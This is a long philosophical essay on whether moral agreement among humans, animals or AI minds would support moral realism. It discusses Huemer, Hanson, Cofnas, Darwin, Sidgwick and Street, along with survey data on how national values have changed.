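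Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain beliefs quite often. He proposed testing whether a fact is irrelevant to an explanation by asking whether the same thing would have happened without it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list some of his results. If what the children did to the cat had not been wrong, the onlooker would not have condemned it. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would never have ordered the murder of the Jews, and people would not think him depraved. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly.

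These claims are plausible because the wrongness of an act depends on its other features. If the children had been doing nothing wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and nobody would have objected. But a fact can pass this sort of test without causing anything. On one natural reading, it is true that if the barometer hadn't fallen there would have been no storm, yet barometers don't cause storms.

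There is a bigger problem with using Sturgeon's test to support Hasan's argument. Sturgeon assumes that there are moral facts and then compares a burning cat with an unharmed one. Hasan needs to compare a world where burning a cat is objectively wrong with one where the cat suffers just as much but nothing is objectively wrong. Harman's explanation suggests that the onlooker would be equally horrified in both. (Many realists would say that the second world is impossible. Someone who is unsure about realism still has to ask what they would expect to see if realism were false.)

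Another defence of moral explanations, in a different set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, uses the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it doesn't follow that the dot's being red was irrelevant. If the pigeon also pecks at scarlet and ruby dots, "it pecks at red things" better explains its behaviour as a whole. Likewise, if very different minds all condemned burning cats, robbing widows and breaking promises to the dying, the wrongness of these acts might explain the pattern better than any list of their other features. It would do so only if no simpler non-moral property, such as causing harm, covered the same cases.

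The same notes contain an objection to Harman's assumption that evidence for something must be explained by it. Staying out too long in the sun today is evidence that someone will have sunburn tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn doesn't explain why they stayed out. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Kelly's view of agreement. But the two events are still connected, because too much sun causes sunburn. A realist who gives up the claim that moral facts explain beliefs still has to find some other connection between them.

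It also matters what the moral fact is supposed to explain. *Moral Explanations* distinguishes several cases, including "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise", which explains an event, and "I believe that Hitler was morally depraved because he was morally depraved", which explains a belief. Hasan needs explanations of belief. Injustice might bring down an institution by provoking revolts without causing anyone to believe that the institution was unjust. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, complains that although appeals to moral explanations have been influential, nobody has made the case that moral facts figure in the best explanation of the world.

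### What each kind of realism predicts

Naturalist realists are in the best position to say that moral facts have effects, because they think moral facts are a kind of natural fact. Peter Railton holds that what is good for someone is roughly what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, and that what is right is what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. A society that disregards some people's interests is therefore unjust, and in Railton's example of a country called Badlands, such injustice leads to discontent and revolution. Over time, this pressure might push institutions and moral opinion in the same direction in many places. Richard Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of things, such as friendship and cooperation, that meet human needs and tend to sustain one another. On his view, people can learn about goodness by trial and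 error, much as they learn about health.

On both accounts, people should come to agree to some extent. But an anti-realist can accept all the facts that explain this agreement. Realists and anti-realists both accept that hunger, discontent and revolt occur, and both expect them to change people's minds. They disagree about whether such facts should be called objective moral facts, and no amount of agreement could settle that.

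Naturalists would also expect less agreement than Hasan imagines. For Boyd, goodness concerns human needs, and for Railton, what is good for a creature depends on what that creature would want. Different things would be good for octopuses and machines with other needs. They might work out what is good for humans, as a vet works out what is good for a horse, without coming to share human ethics.

Non-naturalist realists such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch think that moral facts are not part of nature and have no effects. On their view, the wrongness of torture doesn't act on anybody's brain, so they need a separate account of how moral beliefs come to match moral truths.

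Parfit answers that people can recognise some moral truths by thinking, as they can recognise that an argument is valid. He hoped that people would largely agree if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences, and he thought that deep disagreement under those conditions would be a serious problem for his view. This kind of realism does make the prediction Hasan needs. But the prediction comes mostly from the claim that reason can detect moral truths, so anyone who doubts that claim will also doubt the prediction.

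Enoch offers a different account, in reply to Sharon Street's argument that evolution shaped moral beliefs without regard to moral truth. He suggests that survival is generally good and that evolution gave creatures moral beliefs that helped them survive. Their beliefs therefore tend to be true, even though moral truth had no part in producing them. This account may help a realist who already trusts those beliefs, but it does not help the argument from agreement. Evolution would have favoured the same beliefs if survival had no objective value, so agreement is just as probable without moral facts as with them.

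### The comparison with mathematics

Realists often point out that numbers, like moral facts, don't act on anybody's brain. Mathematicians in different countries still reach the same theorems, because each of them can check the proofs.

But this explanation works whether or not numbers exist. Hartry Field has argued that they don't, and he can still agree with other philosophers about which theorems follow from which axioms. Agreement among mathematicians is excellent evidence that a theorem has been proved but poor evidence about whether mathematical objects exist. If ethics is like mathematics, agreement among super-philosophers might show that certain moral conclusions follow from certain premises without making realism any more or less likely. In Heal's terms, the conclusions would be objective without being about anything real.

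Williams rejected even this much of the comparison between ethics and mathematics. He observed that every consistent piece of mathematics is part of mathematics, however trivial or useless. Mathematics can therefore include both a geometry in which a line has exactly one parallel through a given point and a geometry in which it has many. An ethics that permits eating animals and an ethics that forbids it may each be consistent too, but someone deciding whether to eat meat can't accept both. Proof can bring minds to agree only if they already share some premises, and people dispute the premises of ethics.

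### Rivals that also predict agreement

Some anti-realists have as much reason to expect moral agreement as the realist Derek Parfit does. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, derive morality from what it takes to act for reasons. Roughly, they argue that anyone who chooses between aims must value their own capacity to choose, and that consistency then requires them to value the same capacity in others. If this reasoning is sound, humans, machines and any other agents who thought it through would accept the same basic duties. They would agree without having detected any moral fact that holds independently of agents and their commitments.

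Michael Smith's view of reasons, which is separate from his inference from the history of moral debate, is harder to classify. He holds that a person has a reason to do something in given circumstances if a fully rational version of that person would want them to do it. He counts a person as fully rational if they have no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones and a coherent set of desires. Smith claims that all such people would converge on the same desires about what to do. He accepts that if they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind morality requires, and so no moral facts.

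Smith regards his view as a form of realism, because no actual person's approval makes an act right. Others classify it as constructivism, because it still makes moral truth depend on what an ideal person would want. Moral realism requires truth "independently of what anyone thinks or feels", so the dispute is partly about whether "anyone" includes hypothetical people. However it is classified, agreement among very rational and very different minds would support Smith's view more than almost any other, and a lack of agreement would count against it more.

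A post on the Effective Altruism Forum sets aside the question of realism and proposes a "convergent morality thesis", which holds that a non-negligible fraction of possible minds would want approximately the same things after ideal reflection, and that we would also end up thinking those things good. The author gives the thesis a probability of about 75%, but calls the figure "non-robust", and thinks an anti-realist can accept the thesis. One reason to accept it is that people seem to make progress by reflecting, since they arrive at views they could have persuaded their former selves to hold. Another is that a society devoted to making paperclips and a society devoted to making staples would probably both forbid stealing, because theft would interfere with production.

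The author distinguishes three possible outcomes if human morality has outgrown its original use in helping people multiply. Individual humans may still end up with different values (40%), humans may converge on values peculiar to them (15%), or they may converge on values that some alien minds would share (45%). A commenter replied that the overlap seen so far might be mere conformism, in which case we shouldn't expect to agree with societies we have never met. The author also suggests that minds might reach a shared aim by bargaining. Another commenter reasonably objected that compromise doesn't count as convergence.

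Other writers use "moral realism" as a name for convergence itself. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a spectrum of what could happen when minds reformulate their values in terms of a new understanding of the world. At the "moral realism" end, different values become alike, and at the "anti-realism" end, similar values diverge. In this usage, convergence is a sign of realism by definition, because the term no longer refers to truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks or feels.

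| View | Realist? | Would very different minds agree about ethics? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (Railton, Boyd) | Yes | To the extent that their needs are alike |
| Non-naturalist realism (Parfit, Enoch) | Yes | Only if something links their beliefs to moral truth |
| Smith's account of reasons | Disputed | Yes, if they are fully rational |
| Kantian constructivism | No | Yes, if they reason well about what to do |
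| Constructivism based on each agent's own values | No | Only where their values already overlap |
| Expressivism | No | Only if something gives them similar attitudes |
| Error theory | No | They may share moral beliefs, but good reasoners should give them up |

The Bayes factor for realism depends on how a person divides their confidence among the different versions of realism and anti-realism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of their confidence in realism goes to versions on which agreement has a probability of 0.4, and half to versions on which it has a probability of 0.05. A fifth of their confidence in anti-realism goes to views like the Kantian one, on which agreement has a probability of 0.6, and the rest to views on which it has a probability of 0.05. Agreement then has a probability of 0.225 if realism is true and 0.16 if it is false, so the Bayes factor is only 1.4. But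 observing agreement raises the Kantian share of their confidence in anti-realism from 20% to 75%. For this person, agreement is much stronger evidence for Kantian views over other kinds of anti-realism than for realism over anti-realism.

### Access to moral evidence, and the arguments themselves

One objection from forum readers of Hasan's essay was that a creator who wrote an endorsement of Kant in the stars would need access to evidence about morality, and should then be able to share that evidence.

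Hasan replied that people can learn from a reliable source without seeing its reasons. For example, someone with no opinion about vaccines should become more confident that they work after hearing that 90% of scientists think so. He admitted that the creator, unlike scientists, has no track record, and that he has only medium confidence in his assumption that the creator is reliable.

Hasan is right that we needn't see the reasons, but the missing track record is a serious gap. People can check whether vaccinated children catch measles less often, but to score a mind's past moral verdicts, they would need to know the right answers already. A machine could show that it is good at physics or mathematics, and that would be some reason to trust it on other subjects. It would be a reason to trust it on ethics only if general intelligence can find moral truth, which anti-realists deny.

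The other objection was that the AI philosophers' reasoning would be better evidence than their agreement. If a super-philosopher produced an argument about what morality is, people could assess the argument. This seems right wherever people can follow the reasoning. Agreement would then add only the reassurance that several capable minds had looked for a mistake and not found one. Agreement would matter more if the argument were too long or difficult for any human to check.

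The arguments the minds give would also help to show why they agree. If every machine reasoned from the premise that cheats lose their partners, the needs of cooperation would probably explain the agreement. If they all relied on premises common in human writing, we would suspect that the agreement came from the text they had learned from. This evidence is limited, because the reasons a mind gives may not be the ones that led it to its conclusion. Even a sound argument that eating animals is wrong might leave open whether realism is true, since a Kantian constructivist could accept every step. An argument would have to be about the nature of moral truth to support realism directly.

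### Agreement that a theory is false

Error theorists reject every moral theory, so they too expect the agreement against utilitarianism that Hasan counts as evidence for moral truth. In *The Error in the Error Theory*, Finlay divides error theory into the claim that moral judgements presuppose that moral value has absolute authority and the claim that nothing has such authority.

Minds can also easily agree by chance in rejecting a theory. Suppose there are ten competing moral theories and each of five minds independently picks one at random. Together they pick at most five, so there are at least five theories that every mind rejects. The chance that they all reject one particular theory, such as utilitarianism, is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Unanimous rejection would be impressive only if the theory had been a strong favourite beforehand.

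Agreement on a positive claim is much more awkward for error theorists. If super-philosophers examined the case for error theory and still agreed that cruelty is wrong, an error theorist would have to say that they had all kept the same false belief. But Finlay's own position shows why their agreement still might not help the realist. He accepts that nothing has absolute authority, but he denies that moral claims depend on such authority and thinks relational facts make them true. The super-philosophers could agree with him on all of this and still be correct when they say that cruelty is wrong.

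## The human test case: the spread of liberal values

In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and many allowed slavery, which is now illegal everywhere. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the American philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that changes like these are evidence for moral realism. His paper is the fullest attempt to apply the argument from convergence to real data. All the minds involved are human, so their agreement can't rule out a bias that all humans share. But we can learn something about how they came to agree from the records they left.

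### Huemer's single trend

Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean a broad moral outlook, not a political programme. Liberals in his sense regard people as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. He thinks nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, but that illiberal views dominated most of history. Aristotle approved of waging war to capture slaves. Medieval authorities executed people for stealing cabbages, and tortured suspected witches until they named others. As late as 1804, the sitting Vice President of the United States killed a former Treasury Secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks.

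Huemer also cites the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In what he calls primitive societies, other people cause an estimated 10 to 30% of all deaths. Votes for women spread from about 1920, and racial segregation laws in the United States ended in the 1960s.

He treats all this as one trend because the changes fit together. Slavery becoming unprofitable might explain abolition, but it wouldn't explain why women's suffrage and the rejection of torture spread as well. If each change had a separate cause, it would be a large coincidence that they all led towards equal respect for persons. Genes can't be responsible, since attitudes changed within a few generations. Culture explains why a child brought up in a liberal society has liberal values, but not why so many cultures became more liberal.

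Huemer's own explanation is brief: "Why was slavery abolished? Because slavery was unjust." Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, sets out the theory of moral learning behind it. On this theory, people can know some moral truths by intuition, much as they know truths of mathematics, although emotion and upbringing often mislead them. Some people are better than others at recognizing these truths. Most people will accept only small departures from the views around them, so reformers change their society's views a little, and later reformers build on those changes.

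According to this theory, most people learn liberal values from somebody else, like those who copied the sum in Kelly's example. The worldwide ban on slavery is therefore weaker evidence for moral realism than it would be if nearly two hundred countries had each decided on it independently.

### Have values converged?

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Testing Moral Progress* that history shows "change, not convergence". Convergence means that opinions vary less than they used to. If the share of people who accept divorce rises from 20% to 50% in one country and from 40% to 70% in another, both have become more liberal but are no closer together.

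Many ancient societies agreed that slavery was acceptable. If agreement alone were evidence of moral truth, theirs would have been evidence that slavery was permissible. So Huemer needs evidence other than present agreement that the later rejection of slavery came from better judgement than the earlier acceptance of it.

Researchers can directly measure whether values have converged in recent decades. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions every few years, and Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the answers to 40 of these questions. According to *World Value Drift*, a later post by Hanson, values diverged overall among the 76 countries in their data, which covered 406,185 people between 1981 and 2022. The gaps widened most on questions about individual freedom, such as whether homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable and whether children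 should be obedient.

The spread of national averages grew by 141% for the question on homosexuality and by 42% for the one on obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, though the divergence slowed in later years and countries in the same region became more alike.

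These results don't refute Huemer's claim about the last few centuries. The survey began long after most countries had outlawed slavery, and countries differed most on questions about sex, family and death, not conquest or torture. Much of the gap opened because Western countries became more liberal while average views in Asia and Africa changed little. A realist could say that the West adopted liberal views first and that others will follow, as happened with abolition.

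That is at least a prediction, and new data may soon bear on it, since the World Values Survey has invited researchers to join an eighth wave covering 2024 to 2026. But delay doesn't explain why Pakistan moved the other way on obedience. And a realist who counts convergence as support and attributes every divergence to delay is no longer using the data to test realism.

### Wealth as a predictor

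Hanson thinks wealth explains the changes better than moral learning does. Richer nations score higher on one of the two main factors by which national values differ, and this factor accounts for many of the values on Huemer's list. Nations gain more of it as they grow richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a sudden jump in the factor. Yet within a nation, the people who hold these values most strongly are no richer on average than their neighbours. It seems to be the wealth of the society that matters. (Hanson's own guess is that wealth removes the fear that once turned foragers into farmers, so that rich societies drift back to foragers' values.)

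He also draws three predictions from the idea that people are learning moral truth:

- Moral beliefs should change fastest when people gain the most relevant experience or do the most thinking.
- People who know what others believe should learn from them, so moral learning might explain the world's average view but not the large differences between countries at any one time.
- Opinions should move unpredictably. A rational person who could foresee which way the evidence would push them would change their mind at once, so steady trends like the ones Huemer describes shouldn't occur.

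The third prediction is the weakest objection to Huemer. The people in his theory are not ideal reasoners, and their upbringing holds them back, so he would expect a slow, steady correction. The second prediction is harder for him to answer. He can say that culture also stops people from learning from foreigners, but then culture explains most of the differences between countries.

Wealth doesn't explain everything either. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a summary of Jackson and Medvedev's study, compares Hong Kong with Canada. Wealth per person grew by similar amounts in both between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people placed on a work ethic in children fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. Still, countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values throughout the study's four decades, so wealth is probably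 part of the explanation.

A realist could add that wealth pays for schools, books and time to think, and so helps people find the moral truth. The correlation between wealth and liberal values fits that explanation as well as it fits Hanson's. To choose between them, we'd need to know whether wealth improves people's moral judgement or just changes what they want, and nobody has a neutral way to measure improvement in moral judgement.

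### Societies that learned from one another

Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who thinks the history favours anti-realism, argues that the changes on Huemer's list were linked. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to slavery encouraged opposition to racism, and vice versa. In the United States, campaigners for racial and for sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights.

Societies also influenced one another. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, reports Hopster's view that it is unsurprising for societies to come to share a moral outlook when they trade goods and information and depend on each other for resources. Societies also had some of the same experiences, above all the world wars. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 illustrates both points, since governments negotiated it together at the United Nations just after the Second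 World War.

The timing of abolition is awkward for Huemer. People had argued against slavery long before abolition, but on Hopster's account their arguments began to succeed when a market in wage labour offered a workable alternative to slave labour. If some people already had the intuition that slavery was wrong, something else must explain why so many others took so long to agree. Huemer can reply that economic interest had clouded their judgement. That may be true, but economic change would still explain when most people changed their minds.

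Huemer argues that reasoning alone can't have widened people's moral concern, because seeing that membership of a tribe doesn't matter takes a moral insight. Hopster answers that people dislike inconsistency. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may change their mind about the meat when a friend asks what the difference is. But that person could also become consistent by caring less about dogs. Hopster accepts this, and relies on other causes, such as the experience of Nazi rule, to explain why people so often resolved inconsistencies by widening their concern.

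Hopster concludes that anti-realism explains the history better, partly because it can explain moral regress as easily as progress. That advantage is doubtful, because a theory that fits whatever societies do gains little support from what they did. The causes Hopster identifies make Huemer's evidence much weaker, but they don't turn it into evidence for anti-realism.

### Self-interest and empathy

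Cofnas thinks Hopster makes the liberal direction of the trend look too accidental. In every society most people dislike being bullied, exploited or attacked, and when they gain power they tend to make rules against it. Cofnas points out that every nomadic foraging society on record forbids political hierarchy, at least among men. Hierarchy returned with farming, because large populations need leaders, and militaristic states then conquered or absorbed their neighbours. If this is right, part of the modern trend is a return to how humans lived for most of their existence. (Foragers were liberal mainly within their own group. Many were almost permanently at war with outsiders.)

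Self-interest also helps explain the order in which groups won their rights. American revolutionaries declared all men equal but continued to keep slaves. Bett, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, heard a public reading of the state constitution in 1780, sued for her freedom based on its words about equality, and won. French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man but refused women political equality. Olympe de Gouges responded with a declaration of the rights of woman, and died in the Terror.

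Cofnas asks why the first group in each case applied the moral truth about equality only to itself, if it had discovered one. A realist can answer that the revolutionaries grasped the principle but, out of self-interest, failed to see how widely it applied. That is possible, but self-interest then explains both why they demanded rights and why they did not extend them to others.

The second part of Cofnas's explanation is empathy. As states become better at preventing violence, people see less of it and grow more sensitive to it, so they come to object to public hangings and later to all executions. He also doubts that falling murder rates are strong evidence about moral beliefs. The rate in the United States has roughly halved since the 1990s, but nobody thinks Americans used to approve of murder. Even very violent peoples may not value violence. War accounts for about 42% of male deaths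 among the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people. One of their warriors told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but couldn't trust the others to stop.

If self-interest fully explained the spread of liberal values, people should show little moral concern for those who lack the power to demand it. This is largely true of foreigners. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought that was too much, while 6% thought it was too little. But concern for animals, which can't protest, has grown in many countries. Cofnas therefore has to explain that concern by empathy, and it's the part of the trend closest to Hasan's example about eating animals. Whether empathy could be a way of detecting moral truth depends largely on why it evolved.

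Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither side, because realism and anti-realism both predict it. He shows that an anti-realist has good reason to expect liberal values to spread, but he claims only that the two views' predictions are largely the same, so the spread could still slightly favour one of them.

### A realism built on self-interest

*From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) agrees that Cofnas has defeated Huemer's argument for non-natural moral facts. But Arvan thinks the spread of liberal values supports "Enlightened Self-Interest Realism", on which moral truths are truths about what people must do to achieve their own ends. The oppressed gain from ending oppression, and because they tend to revolt, their oppressors usually do better in the long run by giving way.

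Different versions of this view propose different mechanisms. David Gauthier argues that people competing for scarce goods harm one another through side effects such as pollution, so it's rational for them to accept a bargain that limits the harm. He adds that only a fair bargain will win everyone's free consent. Arvan argues that the future is uncertain, and that murder, theft and lying so often end in disaster for the wrongdoer that a prudent person won't take the risk. Historians could in principle check which mechanism was at work, which Arvan counts as an advantage over Huemer's realism.

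Arvan calls these truths "stance-dependent", meaning that they hold because of what people want, so despite its name the view is closer to constructivism than to moral realism. If historical evidence confirmed the view, Hasan's argument would be weaker, because liberal values would have spread for reasons that an anti-realist can fully accept. The view also has trouble with tyrants and slaveholders who prospered all their lives. Arvan admits that they raise a question about whether moral requirements apply to everyone in all circumstances.

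### Leffler's dilemma

Leffler uses the history of moral progress to pose a dilemma for non-naturalism, the kind of realism Huemer shares with Parfit and Enoch. Our moral attitudes owe a great deal to "contingent" influences, such as group loyalty, other people's opinions, and bias. If these influences have no connection with non-natural moral facts, they have almost certainly led us away from the facts. If they do have one, someone has to explain it, and Leffler argues that no good explanation of moral progress will include non-natural facts, which have no effects. Either way, we don't know the non-natural moral facts, so Leffler concludes that non-naturalism is false.

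For the second half of the dilemma, Leffler compares Huemer's theory with ordinary social science. One might suppose, for example, that trade between countries leads people to think better of foreigners and so makes war less likely. Researchers can look for each step in that explanation, and it doesn't require a special faculty of intuition or facts that have no effects. Huemer's theory requires both, and few people who aren't already non-naturalists would say they understand them.

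The argument has two weaknesses. Leffler defines a contingent influence as one that doesn't reliably connect our attitudes with non-natural moral facts, so calling social learning contingent already means denying that it reliably passes on what reformers have correctly seen. Huemer would dispute that. The last step is also questionable, because moral facts might exist without anyone knowing them. Leffler grants that this is logically possible but thinks most non-naturalists would consider it a serious loss. If nobody knew the moral facts, the argument from agreement would also fail.

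Leffler doesn't doubt that moral progress has happened. Despite the dilemma, naturalist realists, constructivists, and expressivists who accept moral truth can still say that slavery's badness helped to end it.

### How people came to agree

Michael Smith inferred from past moral agreement that rational people could settle today's moral disputes too. His examples were slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. People once disagreed just as stubbornly about these, and moral argument helped them reach agreement. Smith thought such argument had been leading them to "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", meaning truths that people can know by reasoning alone.

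But Smith said that argument had settled the old disputes *among other things*, and Patrick Hassan thinks this concession ruins the inference. If other things can produce agreement, Smith has to show that they weren't mainly responsible. Hassan gives several examples of what he calls arational convergence, in which people come to agree for reasons unrelated to rational debate about what is true.

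A speaker may win an argument by eloquence or good looks, or because the other side is afraid to dissent. In an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. Their first reports differed widely, but when they had to describe the movement in front of the group, their reports became more alike.

Values can also spread without argument. From the seventh century, non-Muslims living under Islamic rule paid a special tax in return for legal protection, which gave them a financial reason to convert. Later generations grew up with the new norms. In Scandinavia between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the wealth of Christian neighbours gave nobles a reason to adopt Christianity.

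Huemer would answer that a collection of such episodes can't explain a worldwide trend in one direction. Hassan replies that one social process might produce the whole pattern, as in Nietzsche's account, where oppressed people came to prize equality and compassion because these values protected them and weakened their masters. Any hierarchical society contains people with the same motive, so the same values should appear in many places and spread as people find new uses for them.

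Hassan goes too far in saying that the mere possibility of explanations like this is enough to undermine Smith's argument. A rival explanation weakens the evidence for realism in proportion to how probable it is, and Nietzsche's account is very hard to confirm. Hassan also concludes, more usefully, that anyone who infers realism from moral agreement needs a real history of how the agreement came about. That history would have to show that arguments changed people's minds, and that they did so because they were good arguments.

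The best people to study would be those who changed their moral views against their own interests and the opinion of everyone around them. George Washington, whom Cofnas mentions, came to support abolition in principle while he owned slaves, and his will provided for their freedom after his wife's death. His case is weak evidence because he gave up little in his own lifetime and other people were already arguing for abolition. A slaveholder who had never met an abolitionist, and who freed everyone at once at ruinous cost, would be better evidence, though empathy might still explain the decision.

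Philosophers disagree about why humans turned against slavery, even with centuries of laws, letters and pamphlets to work from. Agreement between very different minds would raise the same problem. To tell whether they had copied one another, adapted to similar pressures or followed good arguments, we would need to know what each mind believed at the start, what it learned from others and what it stood to gain by changing its view. Without that history, their agreement would give little support to realism.

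## Shared evolutionary history, and what animals show

Charles Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if it became as intelligent as a human, but he didn't expect that conscience to be the same as ours. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he imagined people reared like hive-bees. Unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

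If Darwin was right, humans agree about ethics partly because they all descend from the same social apes. Laws and letters from the last few centuries couldn't show this common cause, because it operated long before anyone kept records.

### Cobbe, Sidgwick and the superior bee

The Irish writer Frances Power Cobbe thought Darwin's account of the moral sense was one of the most dangerous ideas since the early eighteenth century. If he was right, she wrote in 1872, our moral sense corresponds to no lasting reality. It is only the prejudice "of this little world and its temporary inhabitants", and better-informed people on Mars would smile at it.

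Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* traces the argument that followed. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed Cobbe's book in the same year and was much less alarmed. "A superior bee, we may feel sure," he wrote, would want a milder solution to the hive's population problem. Darwin answered both in a later edition. He told Cobbe that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of their community, which was close to his own standard of morality. He also doubted Sidgwick's claim that a superior bee would be gentler, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls.

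Lillehammer notices that the two answers are hard to reconcile. If the good of the community justifies what the bees do, it also justifies infanticide wherever infanticide serves the community, and Darwin presumably didn't want to say that.

Darwin expected intelligent bees to have a bee's morality, while Sidgwick expected their intelligence to bring their morality closer to ours. If an intelligent bee condemned the killing of brothers, its ancestry would poorly explain its view. Such agreement between a bee and a human would support Hasan's argument far better than agreement between two humans.

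Sidgwick gave a fuller defence in 1876. He observed that every human faculty, including the one for higher mathematics, grew out of something more primitive. If having evolved were enough to discredit a faculty, we couldn't trust any of them, and we'd have no reason to believe in evolution either. Lillehammer calls the reply powerful but thinks it misses the point. Cobbe was troubled that a different history would have given us different moral beliefs, and this seems less true of arithmetic, since miscounting predators is dangerous whether a creature descends from apes or from bees.

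Sidgwick had a better answer in his ethical theory. He thought a few moral principles are self-evident, among them that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. If such principles are like the axioms of geometry, bees who rejected them would have failed to understand something. Peter Singer has defended a similar position. He says that reason evolved as our other capacities did, but that a creature that has it can follow an argument to conclusions that don't help it pass on its genes.

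On this view, sufficiently rational minds should all arrive at the same axioms, whatever they evolved from, but the axioms leave a lot undecided. A bee could accept that every individual's good counts equally and still conclude that the drones have to die when the hive can't feed everyone. Sidgwick also admitted that his principle of looking after one's own good can conflict with his principle of impartial concern, and that reason might be unable to resolve the conflict. The choice would then depend on non-rational impulses, which a different evolutionary history would change.

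### Whether a radically different morality could evolve

The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson revived Darwin's idea in 1986. They supposed that an intelligent alien species might sincerely regard cannibalism and incest as highly moral. They concluded that human ethics is a product of our particular evolution and has no objective foundation.

Robert Richards, a historian of science, claims that we can't coherently conceive of an alien moral system fundamentally different from our own. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* he accepts that our moral capacity evolved much as Darwin proposed, but holds that our moral judgements are objective and bind everyone.

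That may be partly a point about the word "moral". If aliens had rules that protected nobody and served no one's good, we might refuse to call them a morality. But then all moral beings agree with us to some extent by definition, and agreement that follows from a definition isn't evidence of anything. If Richards means something stronger, Darwin's bees are a problem for him, because their morality seems easy enough to imagine.

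Erik Wielenberg, a moral realist, has also questioned whether social insects show that a very different morality could evolve. Darwin's example combines the family life of a hive with the intellect of a human being, and perhaps evolution can't produce the two together. Nobody knows. (Naked mole-rats, which are mammals, live in colonies with one breeding queen and many workers, so insects aren't the only animals that breed this way. They haven't become philosophers.)

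These doubts help realists answer Cobbe, but they weaken the argument from agreement. Suppose biology allows only one basic kind of morality to evolve. Any intelligent aliens we met would then share ours, whether or not there were moral facts. Their agreement would be good evidence for moral facts only if they could easily have disagreed.

Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, thinks the possibility of disagreement is the real threat to our moral beliefs. He compares our moral outlook to a whale's tail, which is horizontal and moves up and down, whereas a fish's tail fin is vertical and moves from side to side. The horizontal tail has no advantage in the water. Whales have it because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. Mogensen argues that our moral outlook may likewise reflect accidents of our ancestry, and that this is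 a better reason to doubt it than the more popular objection that evolution didn't select for true moral beliefs.

He connects this worry with what philosophers have written about disagreement. But the beings who would disagree with us don't exist, as far as anyone knows, and it isn't obvious why their disagreement should count. Someone could disagree with us about anything, including whether snow is white, and we don't lose confidence over that.

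A thermometer example suggests when a merely possible disagreement should count. If you learn that a second factory, using methods as good as those that produced your thermometer, makes thermometers that read five degrees higher, you should trust yours less. This is true even if you never see one of the others, because you have no reason to think your factory is the better one. The same holds for intelligent bees if they would be as well informed and careful as we are and would still disagree with us after thinking it over. We don't know whether they would meet either condition, so the bees should lower our confidence somewhat but not destroy it.

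By the same reasoning, we should regain some of that confidence if we met creatures with very different ancestors and they agreed with us. It would be like finding that the second factory's thermometers give the same reading.

### Street's dilemma

An evolutionary debunking argument holds that if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified, because evolution shaped them without regard to moral truth. The most widely discussed version is one that the American philosopher Sharon Street published in 2006. It presents realists with a dilemma:

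1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, to help their families and to return favours, and ancestors who thought this way tended to leave more descendants.
2. Realists say that there are moral truths which don't depend on what anyone values. They therefore have to say how natural selection was related to those truths.
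3. Suppose there was no relation. Then selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we had ended up with true moral beliefs. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides choose the course.
4. Suppose instead that there was a relation, because ancestors who could detect moral truths survived better than those who couldn't. This is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a simpler rival. A parent who feels bound to feed a child will feed it, and the child will live to have children of its own, whether or not the parent's feeling corresponds to any moral fact.
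5. So realists must either concede that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken or rely on a poor scientific explanation.

Street thinks we can have moral knowledge because moral truth depends on what we value. If she is right, it is no surprise that our values roughly match the truth.

Realists usually reply that step 4 overlooks the possibility of a third factor that explains both moral beliefs and moral truths. The two could then match without either affecting the other, much as two clocks can agree because one person set them. Enoch suggests, for example, that survival is good and that evolution favoured beliefs that promote it. Wielenberg holds that any creature clever enough to think about whether it has rights does have them, so the same mental abilities account for both the belief and its truth.

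Critics object that each reply starts from a moral claim, such as that survival is good or that clever creatures have rights, even though the argument has put moral claims in doubt. Defenders answer that we're in the same position with our senses, since nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without using it at some point. That seems fair, but Darwin's bees could similarly reply that the survival of the hive is good, that evolution gave them beliefs that promote it, and that their belief that they should kill their brothers is therefore probably true. If the same form of reply can support opposite moralities, it can't show which of them is right.

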